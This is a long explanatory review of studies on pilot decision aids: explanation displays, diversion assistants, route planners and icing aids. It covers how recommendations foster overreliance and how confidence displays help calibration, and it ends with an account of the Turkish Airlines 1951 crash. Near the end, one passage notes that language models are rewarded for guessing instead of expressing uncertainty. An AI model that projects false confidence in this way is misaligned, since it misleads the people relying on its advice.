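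A plain version of the display showed only the software's solution, with the instructions for each aircraft and the smallest distance between aircraft. The other version added a heat map of the alternatives the software had tried. Green areas showed where an aircraft could go while staying more than seven nautical miles from the others, and red areas showed where it could not. A controller could see from the map whether a flight could turn left instead of right. In the SAFE-AI framework, the map is a level 3 explanation, given without text.

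The researchers estimated workload from brain waves. They divided the strength of theta waves at the front of the head, which tends to rise with mental effort, by the strength of alpha waves further back, which tends to fall. The ratio was lower with the heat map (*p* = 0.034), and expertise did not significantly change this effect. The display accounted for only 1.6% of the total variation in the ratio, mainly because people differed so much from one another. It accounted for about 22% of the variation within individuals, somewhat less than the 29–31% for trust in the NASA experiments.

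So a richer explanation can reduce workload, at least when it is a picture that shows something the user would otherwise have to work out. But Cartocci and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately the controllers resolved conflicts. The controllers' effort may have fallen because the heat map made the solution easier to check, or because they checked it less. Brain activity alone can't show which, and the same doubt applies to the NASA results.

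The controllers' opinions were mixed. On the questionnaire, participants were more willing to use the software with the heat map (*p* = 0.048), but the map did not significantly change how much they thought the tool would improve their work. In interviews, the experts ended up favouring the plain display. They worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information, and participants generally thought it more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. The experts had an average of 15 years' experience and could often judge a solution without seeing the alternatives. An airline captain might similarly prefer the plain display at a familiar airport and the map at an unfamiliar one.

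Pictures do not always solve the problems of long explanations either. The literature review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explanations in many kinds of AI system. Some found that heat maps and other explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly in complex visual tasks. Others found that explanations slowed people down, did not increase trust, or added mental load, especially when several kinds were shown at once. Workload also affects how people rely on explanations, so a result from a quiet simulator session may not hold on a difficult approach.

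One compromise is to show a single line and let the pilot ask for more. EASA's draft objectives on explanation depth suggest a similar approach, and *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* proposes a psychological basis for choosing how abstract each layer should be. Busy people may not ask, though. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts who worked with a computer agent on ethically difficult decisions found its explanations useful mostly in retrospect. They seldom requested one during the task, mainly because of time pressure. When they did, it was usually because the agent disagreed with a decision they had already made.

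Pilots have good reason to ask for an explanation when they disagree with the assistant, so designers should have the evidence ready when the two choices differ. This works only if the pilot has already formed an opinion. A pilot who sees the suggestion "Colorado Springs" before looking at a map has no choice of their own to compare it with, and is unlikely to ask why.

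## Diversion assistants: recommendations compared with continuous hints

An assistant that gives hints about nearby airports throughout the flight can help pilots form their own opinion. Researchers at fortiss, an institute in Munich, developed this idea with pilots and then compared it with an assistant that recommends an airport.

### From interviews to two prototypes

*Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) reports on interviews with four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots who had flown fighters. The pilots wanted an explanation when advice differed from what they expected, but they worried more about "clumsy automation", which saves work in quiet periods and adds work in busy ones. For instance, if an assistant had not kept up with a change of plan, they would have to dismiss its unsuitable alerts or type in what it had missed. One pilot said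 that if a human co-pilot had behaved like one research prototype, he would have thrown them off his flight deck.

The team then built two mock-ups and showed them to three pilots (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*). With Global Suggestions, the pilot sets criteria such as fuel or distance to a hospital, and the software ranks the airports. Local Hints, which the researchers call continuous support, never recommends an airport. It keeps a table of the surrounding airports on the screen throughout the flight and marks entries that need attention, such as heavy traffic expected at Frankfurt.

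In *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023), five of the eight pilots preferred Global Suggestions and two preferred Local Hints, although the first three interviewed had seemed to prefer the hints. Five would have liked a combination of the two. Global Suggestions appealed to pilots mostly because its screen was less cluttered and its ranking made the good options easy to see. These preferences are weak evidence, because the pilots only watched a demonstration by video call and four of them saw no great difference in what the two mock-ups did.

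Six of the eight pilots also said they would double-check the software. But when the researchers asked what they would do if it lacked an important fact, such as a new no-fly zone, the pilots disliked having to question it in an emergency. "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself," one said. Both attitudes make sense if the software delivers only a finished answer, because checking that answer properly takes about as much work as choosing an airport. Zhang, Liu and Butz (2023) argued that software that helps with one step at a time may, as a side effect, help pilots judge how much to trust it.

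Hints during normal flight also suit the way pilots already work. They keep a plan B ready and update it as the weather and their position change. Zhang and colleagues cite Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378, from Crete to Hanover in 2000, as an example of a poor diversion. The landing gear did not retract fully, so the aircraft burned extra fuel. The captain chose not to land at Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, where the aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway. A table showing the fuel left on arrival at each airport might have helped, but only if the software had allowed for the drag of the landing gear. One of the first three pilots demanded that sort of recalculation.

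### Four versions and three emergencies

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, turned the mock-ups into a working prototype and tested it with 32 pilots from four German airlines. All but two were first officers, and their median experience was 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot sat alone at a desktop Airbus A320 simulator, with a tablet beside it running one of four versions of the assistant. Eight pilots used each version.

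| Version | During normal flight | After an emergency begins |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | A map and a table of airports, with runways, weather, flying time and fuel on arrival |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The same table, ranked by the software, with up to three recommended airports and with yellow or red marks on weak points |
| Hints | The table, with yellow or red marks on possible problems | The same table, with the marks adjusted to the emergency and no recommendation |
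| Both | As with hints | As with recommendations |

The "AI" was a scoring function that the researchers had tuned by hand. It gave each airport a score of the form

*w*₁*f*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*x*ₙ),

where each *x* is a fact about the airport, such as the crosswind, each *f* turns that fact into a subscore, and each *w* is a weight. The subscores penalised an airport more for missing a requirement than they rewarded it for exceeding one. As an invented example, suppose the weights are equal, a surplus of 10% earns 0.01 and a shortfall of 10% costs 0.1. An airport that exceeds all three requirements by 20% scores 0.06. An airport that exceeds two by 50% and misses the third by 10% scores zero, so one small fault outweighs two large advantages.

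The researchers argue that with so many criteria, pilots could trace a recommendation back to its causes no better than if a neural network had produced it. That argument is reasonable for a test of how people treat advice, but the results cannot show how pilots would handle the less predictable errors of machine learning.

In the first scenario, an engine failed on the climb from Geneva towards London. The software recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, good advice that was meant to establish trust. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland. The software recommended Casablanca, and the researchers expected pilots to resist, because four other pilots in a focus group had said they would go to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife. In the third, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before an aircraft from Egypt was due to land there.

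Thirty of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle after the engine failure. In the heart attack scenario, 31 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. This scenario therefore did not test what pilots do with a recommendation they dislike, so only the Hamburg closure could measure overreliance.

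### Hamburg closes and Hanover fills up

The Hamburg scenario came from one pilot's experience. Hanover is the usual alternate for Hamburg, but other crews also divert there when Hamburg closes, and in the real event it ran out of room. The pilot had told the team that he landed at an airport on the way, because circling above a crowded Hanover could have used up the fuel he needed to go anywhere else.

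The software recommended Hanover because it had no data on traffic. The researchers had also given Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig slightly worse weather, so that Hanover would look better at first glance. They had told every pilot beforehand that the software used only the data in the table. If a pilot brought up traffic at Hanover, the researchers replied that the airport was already running out of capacity. They counted choosing Hanover as overreliance only if the pilot had not considered traffic at all.

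Besides the results, the table includes a 95% interval for each group's share and the number of pilots who gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover, both calculated from the published counts.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 95% interval for that share | Risk compared with no AI (95% interval) | One-sided *p* | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
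| No AI | 1 of 8 | 2–47% | | | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 41–93% | 6 times (0.92–39.18) | 0.02 | 2 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 22–78% | 4 times (0.56–28.40) | 0.14 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 14–69% | 3 times (0.39–23.07) | 0.28 | 5 of 8 |

Only the group with recommendations alone differed significantly from the group without AI. Its interval still includes 1 (no added risk) because the interval comes from an approximation that works poorly with such small groups, while the *p*-value comes from an exact test. The result is fragile, since *p* would have been 0.06 if five pilots instead of six had chosen Hanover. It would also no longer be significant under a strict correction for three comparisons, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. Recommendations probably made pilots more likely to overlook the traffic, but the data fit anything from almost no effect to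 a very large one.

The difference between recommendations and hints is much less certain. Six of eight against four of eight gives a one-sided *p* of about 0.30, and six against three gives 0.16. If the true rates were 75% and 50%, researchers would need about 58 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025), a later summary, states that hints "led to less overreliance" than recommendations, which the counts suggest but don't establish.

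The harm from recommendations looks smaller in the last column of the table, which counts only pilots who mentioned the traffic. It excludes two pilots without AI who made the safer choice of avoiding Hanover only because Berlin was closer. That leaves five pilots without AI against two with recommendations, a difference that could easily be chance. By this measure, pilots with both kinds of help did as well as pilots with no AI. But the measure depends on what pilots said while thinking aloud, and some may have considered the traffic without mentioning it.

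A second pilot might have caught the omission. Pilots with recommendations thought of the traffic 25% of the time. If both members of a crew had that same chance, independently of each other, at least one would think of it 44% of the time. But two people reading the same recommendation are unlikely to think independently. One captain in the study said he avoids giving his own opinion first because a first officer will tend to agree with it.

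### A red mark on a usable runway

Half the pilots with hints chose Hanover even though nothing on their screen recommended it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the display's colours influenced them. Berlin and some other airports reported braking as "medium to good", meaning that the runway was slightly wet, and the software marked this in red. Pilots without AI saw the same words uncoloured, and either called the braking not critical or did not mention it.

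Many pilots with coloured tables also considered the braking acceptable but found the red hard to ignore. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," said one pilot with hints, who added that this had made her look at Hanover. Some pilots searched for airports without any marks. A pilot who does that is using the hints to rank airports, so the designer's threshold for red affects the decision.

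Airline pilots have good reason to react to red, because crew alerts use it only for warnings. A damp but usable runway would hardly merit even a caution. The designers could have left such a runway unmarked, or marked it only if the stopping distance became tight. All 32 pilots accepted the highlights in principle, and seven stressed that highlights must make sense to be useful.

### Reasoning forwards and backwards

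Many airlines teach pilots to make decisions using FOR-DEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). A pilot who follows these steps reasons forwards, from the facts to a choice. A recommendation encourages the pilot to reason backwards from "Hanover", looking for anything wrong with it. Backward reasoning can work well if the problem is on the screen, but nothing in the table would have led a pilot to consider the other aircraft leaving Hamburg.

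The pilots' comments while deciding fit this account. After the engine failure, all eight pilots with recommendations started from the recommended airports, while pilots with hints more often came up with their own options. In the heart attack scenario, several pilots with hints had already decided where they would go if something urgent happened. Most of those with both kinds of help used the recommendation of Casablanca to confirm a choice they already had in mind. In the Hamburg scenario, three of the pilots with only recommendations set them aside and looked for options themselves. Two of these three thought of the traffic, and no one else in their group did.

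Two pilots are too few to prove that forward reasoning prevented the mistake. Naturally sceptical pilots may be more likely both to ignore recommendations and to think of traffic. NASA's planner studies raised a similar possibility, that advice with convincing reasons draws pilots away from their own knowledge, but had equally little data to settle it.

Preparation helped less when events interrupted it. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had moved, so they had to reassess the airports. Before Hamburg closed, most pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. Their plans were of little use when they instead needed a convenient airport near the destination.

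The experiment probably overstated the benefit of the hints in another way. Each scenario began only a few minutes before the emergency, and the pilots must have known that something was about to happen. One pilot in the earlier interviews had experienced four or five diversions in twelve years. It is unclear whether he would still study a table of airports on his two-hundredth uneventful flight. Nine pilots in the 2024 study thought that regular use would make them familiar with the system before they needed it, which is plausible. But people also stop noticing marks that never matter, and the study was too short to show which effect is stronger.

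### Why recommendations saved no more time than hints

Recommendations should lead to faster decisions than hints because they leave the pilot less to do, and Zhang and colleagues expected this too. They timed each decision from when the pilot opened the assistant or switched it to emergency mode until the pilot announced an airport.

| Scenario | Comparison | Seconds saved (95% interval) | *p* |
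|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Recommendations against no AI | 85 (−4 to 174) | 0.066 |
| Engine failure | Hints against no AI | 99 (10 to 188) | 0.025 |
| Engine failure | Both against no AI | 119 (30 to 208) | 0.006 |
| Heart attack | Both against recommendations alone | 82 (−6 to 170) | 0.073 |
| Hamburg closure | All four versions | No clear difference | 0.66 |

After the engine failure, all three AI versions seemed to save time, and the differences among them were not significant. Pilots compared several airports in detail, and the software made that easier. In the heart attack scenario, pilots without AI were about as fast as those with recommendations or hints, since they mostly checked the nearest airport. Nobody hurried when Hamburg closed, because the aircraft had plenty of time.

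Recommendations alone were no better than hints because the software found a good airport quickly, but pilots used the time saved to check it. Pilots with hints had already read some of the relevant information before the emergency. Adding a recommendation helped most when a pilot had already thought of the same airport, which is probably why the version that combined hints and recommendations did best in the heart attack scenario.

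That last result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because it is significant only at the 0.1 level. The time saved is also small compared with the consequences of the choice of airport. An airliner cruising at 450 knots covers about ten nautical miles in 82 seconds, whereas choosing Faro over Casablanca would have added about ten minutes to the flight. Saving a minute is useful in a medical emergency, but only if the assistant doesn't lead the pilots to choose the wrong airport.

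### What the pilots asked for

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they now have to collect from several places. Pilots at some airlines fill in much the same table by hand. The version without AI already provided this overview, so much of the assistant's value came from bringing data together rather than judging it. But six pilots found the full table overwhelming, and many wanted the software to hide or play down what didn't matter. One said he gains nothing from reading that visibility is excellent.

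Seventeen pilots asked what the figures included, such as whether the flying time to an airport included the approach, whether the fuel on arrival included the legally required reserve, and whether the stopping margin allowed for the failed engine. Far fewer asked how the AI worked. Three asked why it had recommended a particular airport, four asked how it weighted the criteria, and four asked why it had highlighted something.

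A designer can answer most of the seventeen pilots' questions with a few words in a column heading, such as "fuel after approach, reserve included". Pilots could learn these definitions in training, so they would have nothing extra to read in an emergency. Three pilots asked about the reasons for a recommendation, and they still need an answer, particularly if the recommendation surprises them. But explaining the scoring function at length would not clarify whether the fuel figure included the reserve.

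Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Supporters said that a ranking lets them concentrate on good options quickly, and that it is a pilot's job to question the system anyway. Four pilots pointed out that software could correct human mistakes too, for instance by suggesting a suitable airport that the crew did not know well, and that it does not overlook things under time pressure.

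Opponents of recommendations felt that a ready answer takes the decision away from them. One described the temptation as "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Another, who had used the version without AI, expected recommendations to slow him down, because he would want to use the advice, question it and decide for himself at the same time. The Hamburg results support the first objection, and the decision times give some support to the second.

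As a compromise, several pilots proposed that the software show its recommendation only after the crew has chosen an airport. Because the crew would form its opinion without seeing the recommendation, agreement between the two would still be informative. But the crew would have no recommendation during the longest part of the decision, so hints before the choice would be a useful addition.

The prototype also let pilots edit the criteria, and some did so when the software did not recommend the airport they favoured. They relaxed requirements they considered unimportant until the software recommended it, then took the recommendation as confirmation of their choice. Editing is useful when a preset limit doesn't fit the situation, but a recommendation obtained this way is very weak confirmation, because the pilot changed the criteria to get it. One pilot could not get his favourite recommended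 whatever he changed, which made him reconsider.

### Rankings, routes and running messages

DLR has developed a similar assistant for finding alternate airports. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, tested it in online sessions with 14 pilots. Their prototype ranks airports on five factors: stopping margin, fuel on arrival, distance, crosswind and forecast storm clouds. It uses a method called TOPSIS, which compares every airport with two imaginary ones, one with the best value on each factor and one with the worst. If *d*⁺ is the distance from the best and *d*⁻ the distance from the worst, the score is

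*d*⁻ / (*d*⁺ + *d*⁻),

so a score near 1 is good. All five factors have equal weight, which can mislead in an emergency. Put each factor on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and imagine one airport that is best on four factors but has the worst crosswind. Its score is 2/3, or 0.67. An airport at 0.6 on all five factors scores 0.60 and ranks below it. In one of the two test scenarios the rudder had jammed, which limited the acceptable crosswind to 15 knots. The first airport might then be unusable despite its higher rank.

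The prototype deals with this outside the ranking. Pilots can filter out airports with too much crosswind, and the software colours unsuitable runways red and gives the reason when they point at one. These red marks are easier to defend than the one on Berlin's damp runway because they stand for a definite limit.

Most pilots rated the prototype favourably. The feature they liked least was a bar chart comparing airports, which most said was complex and took practice to read. Thirteen of the 14 said the filters did not cover what their airlines need, such as maintenance, medical care and ground handling. The study did not compare the prototype with another version. The pilots could not operate the software themselves and neither failure was urgent, so Paul and colleagues draw no conclusions about emergencies under time pressure.

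They also mention HARVIS, a rerouting tool based on deep learning, whose test pilots did ask for more insight into how it arrived at its suggestions. This suggests that pilots' questions depend on what the tool shows them. A table of airports shows the facts behind a ranking, so pilots ask what those facts mean, while a route from a neural network shows less about how it was produced.

*Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, by Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, describes COMBI, a prototype from the European HAIKU project. The pilot first ranks three "intentions" on a triangle: passenger comfort, airline profitability and the pilot's own mental comfort. The software then suggests safe routes around bad weather and scores each one on all three. Six airline pilots tried versions that offered three routes, two routes, or a single route when the threat was minor.

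The pilots preferred having three routes but decided faster with one. Hentati and colleagues thought pilots may have accepted the single route because it was acceptable, even if it was not the best for them. The study had only six pilots and published no decision times, so this is only an observation, but it resembles what happened with Hanover. The pilots understood passenger comfort and profitability well but found their own mental comfort harder to assess. Stating an intention is a compact way to steer an assistant only if the software's definition of that intention matches the pilot's.

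Another DLR prototype extends Würfel and colleagues' Intelligent Pilot Advisory System to ordinary flights. It monitors the route and destination and sends unsolicited messages, sorted into information, notifications and warnings. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) tested it with 18 pilots in a cockpit simulator, using messages written by hand because the AI did not exist yet. Only nine of the pilots could open pages giving the source of each message, a confidence level and details of the airport.

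The explanations made little difference to pilots' trust on several questionnaires. One question asked whether they had enough information to trust the system adequately. In the second of two flights, pilots with explanations rated this higher than those without, averaging 3.78 out of 5 against 2.67, but with so many questions, a difference like that could arise by chance. Yet 14 of the 18 pilots wanted more explanatory detail than they had. In interviews, the pilots asked mainly for the source of the data and the time of the last update, and were unsure what they would gain from a confidence level.

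Several pilots forgot that they could open the explanations until someone reminded them. Others missed new messages even though a pop-up appeared and the number on an icon changed, while several found the pop-ups distracting. Eight pilots wanted a sound only for warnings, six wanted one for notifications as well, one wanted one for every message and three wanted none. Most thought a message about air taxis flying far below them was unnecessary.

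Six of Ternus's pilots also asked to see how much capacity the surrounding airports had and where other aircraft were heading in a diversion, which is the information missing from the Hamburg scenario. Adding it would remove one way for pilots to be misled, but the next important omission could be a strike or a broken fuel truck. No table will contain every fact that might matter, so an assistant also has to keep pilots in the habit of thinking about what it omits.

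### From rankings to language models

A pilot could tell a language model some of those omitted facts. Zhang and Reicherts describe an experiment on investors, not pilots, that compared two ways of using a language model. RecommendAI suggested a set of funds with short explanations. ExtendAI first asked people to write down their own plan and reasons, then added comments about risks and gaps.

People using ExtendAI diversified their investments slightly better and made fewer trades. They found its comments easier to relate to their own thinking, but RecommendAI gave them more new ideas, and preferences were evenly split. Timing was part of the difference. Early advice can fix a person's attention on one answer, while late advice comes after they have made up their mind. The researchers suggest commenting when a person has a rough idea but is still weighing it up, which in FOR-DEC would be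 at the pause before the decision.

Writing out a plan would take a pilot too long in most emergencies. But two-pilot crews already discuss their options aloud when they work through FOR-DEC, so an assistant that could follow the conversation might comment without making them type. In the Hamburg scenario, it could wait until the crew had chosen Hanover and then ask whether they had checked the traffic. It would have to understand them over engine noise and radio calls, and its comments would add to what they already have to listen to.

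## Icing and route-planning aids: noticing that the advice has become unreliable

The software that recommended Hanover never had traffic data, and the pilots knew which data it used. An assistant can also become unreliable after months of good advice, when a sensor fails or the weather stops matching the forecast. This change is harder to notice because the assistant's messages may look exactly as they did before.

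### Bad input, wrong output and worse decisions

A pilot might notice bad input, such as an outdated weather report, at a glance if the display shows the report's age. Wrong output is harder to recognise because the pilot needs other evidence of the right answer. An assistant can also misuse good data and give a wrong answer, or reach the right answer from bad data by luck.

Pilots find it even harder to notice when the assistant is making their own decisions worse. A pilot makes each decision only once, with or without the assistant, and never learns how the flight would have gone otherwise. Most poor decisions also end safely, so a crew that follows bad advice to a short, wet runway and stops 200 metres from the end may conclude that the advice was good.

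Researchers can measure this harm by giving an aid to some people and not to others. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes such an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the instruments, and those with the aid did worse. No student could have discovered this alone, since each flew under only one condition.

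### A route planner that took the forecast as fact

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested software that helped pilots route a flight around bad weather. Thirty airline pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each used one of three versions. All three versions let the pilot sketch a route on a map, leg by leg, and then calculated the fuel and arrival time. Two could also search for the shortest route within set limits on turbulence and rain, either when the pilot asked or automatically, as soon as the software detected a problem.

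The software's route search treated weather forecasts as certain. Layton and colleagues deliberately included a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio on which this led to bad advice, even though the forecast was realistic. The software automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. With slightly looser limits on turbulence and rain, it would have suggested a better route to the west.

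| Version | Pilots who worked out routes in more than one direction | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots versus one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

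Nearly all the pilots who received the automatic suggestion also worked out alternatives. Several produced the western route but rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight. They then returned to the eastern route, apparently without considering how uncertain the storms around it were. In the debriefing, one of them said he would prefer the western route after all, as did the pilot who had sketched the eastern route himself. Both knew enough to recognise a poor decision, but did so only in hindsight.

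A flight from Portland to the Chicago area gives firmer evidence that suggestions change how pilots think. All 30 pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms. In each of the two groups that could get suggestions, nine of the ten pilots took the software's route, which turned south close to the forecast storms. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes, two chose that one and six stayed farther from the storms. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (*p* < 0.004).

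Layton and colleagues attribute this to what the pilots looked at. A pilot who was sketching had to zoom in on the turning point to draw the next leg. There the pilot could see that the route passed close to the storms, and had to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine. The researchers had predicted this effect in general terms, but admit that they had not foreseen it on the Portland flight.

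All the northern routes on that flight were acceptable, and suggestions were useful elsewhere. On a flight from Oakland, four of the ten sketchers went south of a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the wind map. On the way to San Antonio, one sketcher flew around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route. Removing the suggestions would therefore have protected some pilots from a bad route but left others to find an inefficient one.

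### Right and wrong advice about ice

Ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back of the aircraft. The remedies are nearly opposite. A pilot lowers the nose and adds power when the wing stalls, but pulls back and raises the flaps when the tailplane does. Advice that misidentifies where the ice is can therefore lead a pilot to make a stall worse.

Pilots have few ways to check such advice. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. Pilots cannot see the tailplane from their seats, and at night they may see very little ice anywhere. The project proposed software that would measure how ice was changing the way the aircraft flew.

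Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two ways of presenting such a system's advice. A status display showed the pilot where the ice was, and a command display showed what to do about it. Nine pilots used each display and nine flew without an aid. Each pilot made 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The information was right 70% of the time.

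Accurate information from either display helped pilots deal with the ice, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those who had no aid. Bragg and colleagues report the stall rates for the two displays combined.

| Information the pilot received | Stalls |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

These rates make it possible to estimate whether the aid did more good than harm. If accurate and inaccurate information came in equally difficult conditions, an aid that is right 70% of the time leads to stalls in

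0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%

of cases, compared with 30% for pilots without it. To break even, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time, because (89 − 30) / (89 − 18) ≈ 0.83. That is well above the 70% at which Wickens and Dixon's line through many laboratory tasks crossed from harm to benefit.

A pilot using this aid would find it right seven times in ten and could easily conclude that it was worth having. A pilot who stalled after bad advice could not tell whether the advice was to blame, since nearly a third of unaided pilots also stalled. The harm can be seen only by comparing groups of pilots.

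Inaccurate information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that in high-risk work a status display may be better than a command unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, suggest that a command might be preferable when the pilot must respond to a stall at once, even if it is sometimes wrong. That exception is hard to defend for an aid that confuses wing and tailplane ice in three cases out of ten, but it makes more sense for a terrain alarm, because an unnecessary climb usually does little harm.

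### Showing how confident the aid is

A pilot who is told that an aid is right 70% of the time still can't tell whether its current advice is right. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots advice from an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence level. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator.

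Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals are the most encouraging result, because an aid's error does less damage if the pilot is still willing to abandon its advice. In a later account, *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) says that the pilots who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task. They were especially likely to follow wrong advice when their workload was high.

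The display could turn a harmful aid into a useful one. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the 70% aid's advice comes in easy cases, where it is right 95% of the time, and half in difficult ones, where it is right 45% of the time. At the stall rates above, a pilot who could tell these cases apart and followed the aid only in the easy ones would stall in about 22% of the easy cases and 30% of the difficult ones. That is 26% overall, compared with 30% without the aid and 39% with the aid but no confidence display. The calculation assumes that pilots can ignore advice as if they had never seen it, which the route-planner results make doubtful.

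The extra display may also take up attention. The pilots had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. Price reports that McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden. She rightly objects that the test cannot detect an added burden if everyone misses the failure anyway.

Price's own experiments tested people choosing prescription drug plans, not pilots. She found no difference in trust or performance between people who saw various confidence displays and people who saw none. A confidence figure may help an expert who can do something else when confidence is low, but it may do little for someone who has no better way to choose.

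McGuirl and Sarter's result also depends on their definition of system confidence, which Price quotes as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". Outside an experiment, the software has to make that prediction itself. Its confidence is calibrated if advice it labels 80% certain is right 80% of the time. If the aid in the example had displayed 95% in every case, pilots would have followed it in the difficult cases too, and the stall rate would have returned to 39%.

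Learned systems can make confident errors because they produce an answer even for inputs unlike their training data, and the same model often produces both the answer and the confidence figure. Liotta's 2026 example of the missing runway number is one such error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common training and testing methods reward language models for guessing instead of expressing uncertainty. A transcript should therefore mark its uncertain parts.

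In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue that people have to keep adjusting their trust in an AI system when its performance fluctuates or other sources contradict it. A contradicting source is especially valuable to a pilot because it can expose an error even when the system is confident.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: the crew noticed the bad input

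The crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 had such a contradiction on their displays. They identified the faulty instrument but did not realise that another system depended on it. On 25 February 2009 their Boeing 737-800, carrying 135 people from Istanbul to Amsterdam, hit a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

The Dutch Safety Board's investigation report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), explains the technical fault. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, normally used the left of the aircraft's two radio altimeters and would switch to the right one only if the left one detected a fault in itself. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet but classed this reading as valid, so no fault message appeared and the autothrottle did not switch.

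The autothrottle is supposed to reduce thrust to idle just before touchdown, below 27 feet. With the flaps partly extended and a measured height of −8 feet, it did so when the aircraft was actually at about 2,000 feet. The autopilot was using the correct height from the right-hand altimeter, so it kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on the descent path while the speed fell.

| Local time | What the crew could see or hear | What was happening |
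|---|---|---|
| 10:15 to 10:23 | Several landing gear warnings, and −8 feet on the captain's display | The left altimeter was giving a false height |
| By 10:24:23 | The word "RETARD" on both pilots' displays, and the thrust levers moving back | The autothrottle had stopped holding the selected speed |
| 10:24:36 | The safety pilot saying that a radio altimeter had failed, and the captain agreeing | The crew had identified the bad input |
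| 10:25:23 | The speed dropping below the selected 144 knots | The aircraft was at about 750 feet with too little thrust |
| Before 10:25:47 | The frame around the speed changing colour and flashing at 126 knots | The aircraft was getting close to a stall |
| 10:25:47 | The control column shaking | The stall warning had begun, at about 460 feet |

For about a minute, "RETARD" was the only sign that the autothrottle would not hold the speed. The crew got no message that the autothrottle was using the altimeter they had just called faulty. The manuals they used in flight had no procedure for an altimeter error, and their training had not covered its effects in enough detail. The Board concludes that they could not have known about the connection.

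Idle thrust also looked normal at first. The controller had turned the aircraft towards the runway late, so it met the descent path from above and had to lose height and speed. By the time thrust should have increased, the pilots were finishing the landing checklist. The captain was also instructing the first officer, who was flying, and the safety pilot was passing messages to and from the cabin. The speed was below the selected value for 24 seconds before the stall warning, and none of the three reacted.

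When the control column shook, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds after the warning began, the levers were fully forward, but the aircraft had already stalled and was too low to recover.

The Board blamed the crew as well as the altimeter, because they failed to monitor the speed and did not carry out the stall recovery correctly. They should also have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, because they had not finished preparing to land. The Board recommended that Boeing and the US and European regulators assess an audible low-speed warning, which would have alerted pilots who were looking at a checklist.

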